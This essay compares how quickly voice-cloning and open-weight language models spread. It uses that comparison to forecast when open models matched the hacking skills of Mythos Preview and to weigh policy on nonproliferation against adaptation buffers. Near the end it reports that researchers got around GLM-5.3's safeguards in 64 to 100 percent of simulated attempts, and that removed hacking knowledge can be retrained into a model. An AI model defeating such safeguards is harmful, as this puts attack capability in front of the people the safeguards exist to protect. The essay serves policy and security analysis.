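Better algorithms also seem to have cut the cost of training more than better hardware did. If Betker's eight gaming cards ran throughout the training of Tortoise, they used roughly 17,000 to 70,000 hours of card time on about 50,000 hours of speech. Training the main *CLEAR* model of 2025 on the same amount of speech took about 700 hours of card time. That is 25 to 100 times less, and better hardware would explain a factor of about three. The comparison is rough, since the models differ in design and Betker was learning as he went. At the assumed rental price of 50 cents an hour, *CLEAR*'s training run would cost about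 $350.

The largest drop in cost for users, from $1,000 or more to $5, came from algorithms and data together. Once developers could train on large amounts of automatically transcribed speech, zero-shot cloning removed the need for an actor and for separate training for each voice. *U-Style* (2023) rebuilt VALL-E on 5,000 hours of Mandarin, 4,500 of them collected from the internet, and called models of this type "data-hungry". A different design can work with far less data. StyleTTS 2 used 245 hours, less than half a percent of what VALL-E used.

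In the last step, the cost fell from a few dollars to nothing because developers gave trained models away. Training Kim and colleagues' largest model would cost about $45,000 in chip time, at an assumed $5 an hour, and its users pay none of that.

The basic version of the model fits voice cloning worst here, because in it people can use only the AI models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues also discuss paid access and public release as separate routes. A public release takes a capability from the large company to the individual in a single step.

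Voice cloning could reach fraudsters once one capable developer could afford to train a model and was willing to publish it, so it mattered little when fraudsters could afford to train their own. In Betker's case, this took a computer costing between $15,000 and $20,000, in the spring of 2022.

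## What the case predicts about cyberattack, biological and other AI capabilities

The language models behind chatbots and programming assistants also spread when a developer publishes a trained model. Several organisations estimate how far the best free models lag behind the best commercial ones, and most of their estimates are between two and ten months. The lag for copies of VALL-E was seven to 20 months.

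### How far free language models trail the leaders

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many standard tests into one score for each language model. By this score, the best open-weight models from January to late May 2026 were on average four months behind the best closed models, which developers keep on their own computers. Epoch AI measured the lag for each day by finding the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not clearly better than that day's best open-weight model. Its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

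The size of the lag depends on how "clearly" is defined. Every score is uncertain, so the researchers recalculated them many times from random resamples of the test results. They counted an open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the recalculations, which is a generous threshold. When they required its best-estimate score to be higher, the lag grew to six months. Kimi K2.6, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6, between OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 (150.0) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro of November (153.5), but each score could be off by several points.

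The lag also depends on whether a test's questions are public. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, gives a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Epoch AI's researchers suspect that developers of open models tune them more aggressively to the public tests. A criminal's target is more like a private test, so the longer lag is probably the better guide to misuse.

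The newest comparison, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched each major open model's score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because 29 more days had passed without a better open model appearing. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind on release. These figures exclude any models the leading laboratories were running privately.

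Raschka puts Meta's Llama 3.1, the large open model released in July 2024, only 71 days behind closed models. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, rescales the scores so that each era's best result is 100. It judges that open models caught up with GPT-3.5 Turbo, then over a year old, with that same release. Both estimates can be right, because they rely on different tests.

People who run models at home face a longer lag. Epoch AI worked out what fits on one RTX 5090, a gaming card that cost under $2,500 in August 2025. Of the card's 29.8 gibibytes of usable memory, the text in progress takes about 6.6 and other overheads take 2. The remaining 21.2 can hold a model of roughly 40 billion parameters, at 0.54 bytes per parameter. The best models of that size trailed the leaders by 6.3 to 12.4 months, depending on the test. A long piece of reasoning can need 15 gibibytes for its text alone, which would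 cut the limit to about 25 billion parameters. The lag is therefore probably longer for tasks with many steps, such as a cyberattack.

### Measuring hacking skill

In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published its first comparison of how well open and closed models can hack. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses 70 short tasks, each testing one skill, such as finding a flaw in a program. It also uses "cyber ranges", simulated company networks that a model has to break into and work through without help.

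GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released in February, four months earlier. On The Last Ones, a 32-step range that AISI thinks would take a human expert 20 hours, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it measured for open models released between January and September 2025.

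The open models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a full attempt at a range cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model, though V4-Pro didn't get as far. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 on short tasks that both models solved every time.

AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it may have slightly underrated them. But its ranges have no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so they are easier to attack than a well-run company's network. AISI considers the range results weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges, and because a model that stalls may lack persistence rather than hacking skill.

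The narrowing may not have lasted. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) compared models on Epoch AI's index of hacking skill and found that the newer GLM-5.3 matched the leading closed models of six to seven months earlier. The two groups of researchers used different tests, but two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had also made unusually large jumps in April. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a similar lag of about seven months in a harmless skill, reasoning about flat-pack furniture.

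| What the researchers compared | Period | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| General ability, Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| General ability, Raschka | November 2026 | 2 months on release, 3 a month later |
| General ability on one gaming card, Epoch AI | August 2025 | 6 to 12 months |
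| Hacking, AISI | Models of January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Hacking, AISI | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking, Barry | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

### Which features carry over from cloning

The lags are of the same order as the shortest ones for voice cloning, but that could be a coincidence. Cloning is a good guide to another capability only if the same things drive the spread of both.

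| Feature | Voice and face cloning | Cyberattack | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the model | Fits a home computer | The best open models need several data-centre cards | As for cyberattack |
| Training data | Public audio and pictures | Public code, plus practice that a computer can mark | Public papers, but little record of practical laboratory skill |
| Performance ceiling | Near in English | None in sight | None in sight |
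| Lawful demand | Dubbing, audiobooks, films | Programming and security testing | Medicine and research |
| Skill the user still needs | Very little | Some | A great deal |
| Physical steps | None | None | Many |
| Who releases weights | Students, hobbyists, companies | A few well-funded companies | As for cyberattack |

Model size is the clearest difference between cloning and hacking. OmniVoice, one of the best free voice cloners, has 0.8 billion parameters. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives 320 billion for GLM-5.3 Flash, an open model in Z.ai's GLM-5.3 line. At 0.54 bytes each, those parameters alone would need the memory of six RTX 5090 graphics cards. A criminal can rent larger machines, but unlike running a cloning model at home, renting leaves records and depends on a provider who can end the contract.

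Training is further out of reach. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5, an open model of January 2026. Suppose a chip does 400 trillion useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour. Then

5.8 × 10²⁴ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 1.45 × 10¹⁰ seconds ≈ 4 million hours

and the final training run costs about $8 million. James Betker trained Tortoise on a computer that cost less than $20,000. A hobbyist cannot do the same for hacking, so its spread depends on perhaps a dozen companies with the money to train such a model and a reason to give it away.

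That may not be a chokepoint, because the companies have commercial reasons to build models with this skill. A model that is good at finding flaws in programs is usually also good at writing programs, which is among the most valuable uses of language models. The lawful market for programming is also far larger than the one that helped cloning spread. A developer of open models who wanted to leave out hacking would have to work out which part of the programming skill to remove.

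The Next Web reported in October 2026, in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, that Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the model's training, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. But the previous model had scored 33 percent, so the new one still gained 48 points. Much of that gain presumably came from general programming ability. Anyone with the weights can also try to train the missing material back in.

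### Why other software could spread faster

Developers of voice models need listeners to judge whether a clone is good, and the automatic substitutes are unreliable. But a computer can check whether a hacking attack on a practice network succeeded, so a developer can let a model attempt thousands of such tasks and reinforce whatever worked, without collecting new human data. Computers can also check results in programming and mathematics.

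Followers can also learn directly from the leaders through distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. X-Voice did something similar when it trained its final model on speech generated by an earlier version. A company that wants to catch up with a commercial chatbot can buy its answers to many questions and train on those. This costs far less than discovering how to produce such answers, and the leader doesn't have to publish anything. Microsoft could prevent outsiders from collecting VALL-E's output at scale by not offering it as a product, but a company that sells access to its model will find distillation hard to stop, even if it forbids it.

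Other forces could slow the spread of these capabilities. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories may pull ahead by training continuously on feedback from their users, and attributes the long-term gap between closed and open models more to economics than to ability. If training costs keep rising, some of the companies that now give models away may stop. Voice cloning did not face this constraint because a good model was cheap to train.

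The lack of a ceiling also matters for defense. A better hacking model helps a software company find and repair its own flaws, whereas a better voice cloner is almost no help to the person answering the phone. If defenders get the most capable model first, they will have repaired some of the flaws an open model could have exploited by the time one reaches the same level. The months of lag therefore help defenders more in cybersecurity than they did in cloning.

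### Why cloning may overstate the danger from biology

A cloned voice is ready to use once the computer produces the file, but a language model with extensive information about biology produces only text. Anyone who downloads such a model still has to obtain materials and equipment, carry out laboratory work that may fail for undocumented reasons, and test the result. Each attempt takes time and money and risks attracting attention. These steps also provide ways to prevent misuse without controlling AI. For example, companies that make DNA to order can check what a customer is requesting.

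Weapons-related knowledge in a closed model will probably reach open models within months, like the model's other knowledge, unless developers manage to keep it out. Turning that knowledge into a working weapon could then take many years, or might never happen. Abuse of ElevenLabs began within about a week of launch, so a forecaster who extrapolated from it would expect far too much too soon. AISI warns that its own hacking results do not support inferences about other capabilities.

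Fraud with cloned voices became a social problem only when a price of $5 let large numbers of people commit it, but one competent group could be enough to carry out a biological attack. If such a group is already trained and equipped but lacks some piece of knowledge, the relevant date is the release of the first open model that can supply it. So although the cloning case overstates how quickly the average person could do harm with biology, the main worry may be a group like this rather than the average person.

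Withholding biological knowledge from everyone would also hamper biologists' work. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that biologists now acknowledge using language models almost as often as specialised AI tools like AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes.

### One case, chosen because it spread

A simple calculation gives a sense of how far famous cases can mislead a forecaster. Suppose that only a fifth of dangerous capabilities spread within a few years, and that researchers are nine times as likely to study one that did. If *q* is the share that spread and *k* is how much likelier they are to be studied, the share of studied cases that spread is

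*k q* / (*k q* + 1 − *q*) = 1.8 / (1.8 + 0.8) ≈ 69 percent

Readers would then see rapid spread in about seven of ten case studies, although it happened in only two of ten cases. These numbers are invented to illustrate a real bias in which cases get studied, and a single famous example cannot correct it.

The figures for language models suffer less from this, because Epoch AI and AISI test leading open models as they come out and would report a growing gap as readily as a shrinking one. The figures still miss capabilities that no test covers, and models that a company trained but decided not to release. An average of the times that open models took to catch up would also leave out every closed model they have not yet matched.

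### When will open models match Mythos Preview?

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a post by Anthropic researchers, calls it the first AI model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself. An exploit is a working method of attack that uses a particular flaw. AISI found that the model could also carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks that would take professionals days. Anthropic gave access only to selected defenders.

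Suppose a forecaster had tried that month to predict when anyone could download an equally skilled model. The forecaster would have added a lag to the announcement date, so the predicted date would have depended entirely on the lag chosen.

| Basis for the forecast | Lag | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of VALL-E: first trained copy to matching scores | 7 to 20 months | November 2026 to December 2027 |
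| Google's 2018 cloning system to a free equal | 42 months | October 2029 |
| AISI's lags for open models of 2025 | 6 to 10 months | October 2026 to February 2027 |
| AISI's lags for mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months | August to November 2026 |

The 42 months can be set aside because most of that time went into making a kind of system that still barely worked, whereas Mythos Preview already worked. The last row uses figures that AISI published only in July, with the caution that they do not show whether open models can repeat the April jump.

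Forecasts based on Raschka's way of measuring lag would also give dates that are somewhat too early. He measures back from a new open model to when a closed model first reached the same score, whereas a forecaster wants to know how long after a particular closed model an open one will match it. If open models improve in large steps, the first to match that closed model may score higher than it did. A closed model would have reached that higher score more recently, so measuring back from it gives a lag shorter than the actual wait.

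The earliest claim of a match came in July, when SecureWorld's *Alert* reported that GLM-5.2 was in roughly the same range as Mythos at detecting flaws. The comparison centred on one type of flaw, in which a website lets users open records that belong to someone else. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not match them either. It scored 32.2 percent overall in the test behind the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), against an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026).

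GLM-5.3 was a more serious candidate. CAISI published an assessment of it on 17 September, just over five months after the Mythos announcement, and called it the most capable open model on cyber. Twelve days later, Fasano and colleagues wrote that models with skills like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits if people see open models as dangerous. But Nathan Lambert, who has long defended open models, agrees. His *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) describes GLM-5.3 as the model that crosses the Mythos threshold. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) puts it only near that level.

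Results on one browser, Firefox, give a rough check. In June, Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview could turn newly disclosed flaws into working exploits in hours instead of weeks, based on tests that included Firefox. In late October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had done something similar. It identified flaws from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users, then built exploits for six versions of Firefox at about $1,000 each. The reports are less than five months apart, although the tasks were different.

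The results are different for longer attacks. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that by May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, and a second range that no model had finished before in three of ten. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular. That was the best result Irregular had seen from an openly available model, but GLM-5.3 still trailed the leaders, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

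The answer therefore depends on what counts as a match, as it did with the copies of VALL-E. For building exploits, open models had come close after five to six months, which is within AISI's mid-2026 range of four to seven months and earlier than any prediction based on the cloning lags. For complete attacks on a network, no test described here shows a match after eight months. That is longer than AISI's mid-2026 range but within the six to ten months it measured in 2025. An open model that finishes The Last Ones in most attempts will probably appear in the first half of 2027. Kimi K3.1 Pro may already be able to do this, since its hacking score rose so much.

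### What happened once the skill was free

Using a software exploit for crime takes more work than using a cloned voice for fraud. The fraudster needs a phone number and a story, while a hacker has to choose targets, get in, avoid notice and turn the access into money. Lambert points out that an attacker with the Firefox exploit would still have to set up a website and get people to visit it. The exploit also costs $1,000, about 200 times what Ethan Mollick paid to clone his voice.

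In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe draws a different conclusion from the same complexity. He argues that no single task limits most of the criminal economy, so a moderately skilled model that helps with every task and that criminals can run privately matters more than a brilliant one that finds rare flaws. If he is right, the worrying date was June 2026, not September.

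There is little evidence of harm so far, and it is hard to interpret. A few weeks after GLM-5.3's weights were released, Lambert wrote that little had changed, and that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview itself had leaked in April. A rush of disclosures of critical flaws in widely used software followed, which people called "Black October". By the end of that month Lambert still largely stood by his view but was nervous about it. More disclosures can mean that defenders are finding flaws before criminals do, but they can also give criminals more to work with until everyone has installed the fixes. Nobody has shown how many of the flaws were found with open models.

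People began abusing ElevenLabs almost immediately, but losses to family-emergency scams stayed small for years. The first few weeks were therefore a poor guide to the total harm from voice cloning, and early abuse of other AI capabilities could likewise lead people to overestimate or underestimate the eventual harm.

### Use the delay, or try to extend it?

Helen Toner, who studies AI policy at Georgetown University, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that governments should treat the first demonstration of a capability as a warning. They should then use the adaptation buffer, the months or years before the capability spreads widely, to build defences. The cost of reaching any given level of AI falls so quickly that preventing its spread would eventually mean controlling ordinary computers, which she considers unrealistic and dangerously authoritarian.

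In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in opposing extraordinary measures. They expect AI to change society gradually, like earlier general technologies, and want policy to make institutions more resilient. They also argue that confining powerful AI to a few companies creates single points of failure, because if a restricted model leaks, defenders who never had access to anything like it will be unprepared.

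*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues the opposite. It calls for states to keep the most dangerous AI capabilities from terrorists and other rogue actors, much as they try to control the materials for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It proposes tracking advanced chips, protecting model weights from theft and building in safeguards against misuse. The argument doesn't depend on stopping everyone, because if a single attack could kill enormous numbers of people, it is worth keeping the number of possible attackers small.

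Cloning supports Toner's claim about feasibility, since the free models run on ordinary gaming computers and no restriction held them back for long. But it is also an awkward example for her, because society made little use of years of warning, and a buffer helps only if somebody has a reason and the money to use it.

The people in charge of Mythos Preview did better. Anthropic's limited release, Project Glasswing, let trusted defenders search critical software for flaws, and Fasano and colleagues report that the search found more than 10,000. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* urged policymakers to treat the model as a national security risk requiring urgent action. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time to prepare. Unfortunately, finding a flaw doesn't protect users until they receive the repair. The Firefox exploits used flaws that Mozilla had already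 repaired but whose repairs had not reached users, and a hospital with old equipment may wait much longer than a browser user for an update.

Nonproliferation is more practical for hacking than it was for cloning, because few companies can train the models. But several of those companies are Chinese, and an American rule would not bind them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that even in the United States, the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models does not cover open ones. Some restraint is possible without a law, since Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 over the risk of cyberattacks. It then released them with safeguards, which Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get around in 64 to 100 percent of attempts in their simulated tests.

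People also disagree about whether attackers or defenders gain more from an open release. Clem Delangue, who runs the model-sharing site Hugging Face, says the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more, and his company used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during a breach. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI told The Next Web that this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. The dispute is partly about speed and partly about money, and a longer buffer would help only with speed.

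For hacking, the evidence favours Toner's approach, with capabilities withheld to give defenders a few extra months. Open models came close to the exploit skills of Mythos Preview within half a year, and defenders made real use of that time. In biology, a few months of warning would achieve little, because defences such as vaccines and better ventilation take years to put in place. A single failure could also be catastrophic. The case for withholding dangerous biological capabilities for as long as possible is therefore much stronger, even if the spread of cloning suggests that this won't be very long.

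### A buffer for the internet's encryption

In early December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI in effect began an experiment with such a buffer. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* announced that, while testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms, are withholding their methods, and see no immediate threat to the public.

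The defence already exists. According to the companies, the weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers, so the remaining task is to switch to those standards. Both companies have brought their switch forward to the first half of 2027, which gives them just under seven months. That is the upper end of the lag AISI measured for hacking. Since the models that found the weaknesses are not yet public, open models of equal skill may take longer than that to appear.

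Two things could shorten the time. First, rivals now know there is something to find. Developers started copying VALL-E within days, but they had a paper that explained the method, whereas rivals here know only that a method exists. Second, two companies found weaknesses independently, so a third may soon do the same, perhaps without telling anyone. Independent discovery also happened with voice cloning, where withholding one system made little difference.

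The companies can change their own systems, but a bank or a government department with thousands of old machines will take longer. The US National Security Agency had already urged operators of the most sensitive American networks on 2 December to speed up the switch, as The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*. The switch protects only messages sent afterwards. Anyone who has recorded messages encrypted with the weak algorithms will still be able to read them if they later learn how to break those algorithms.
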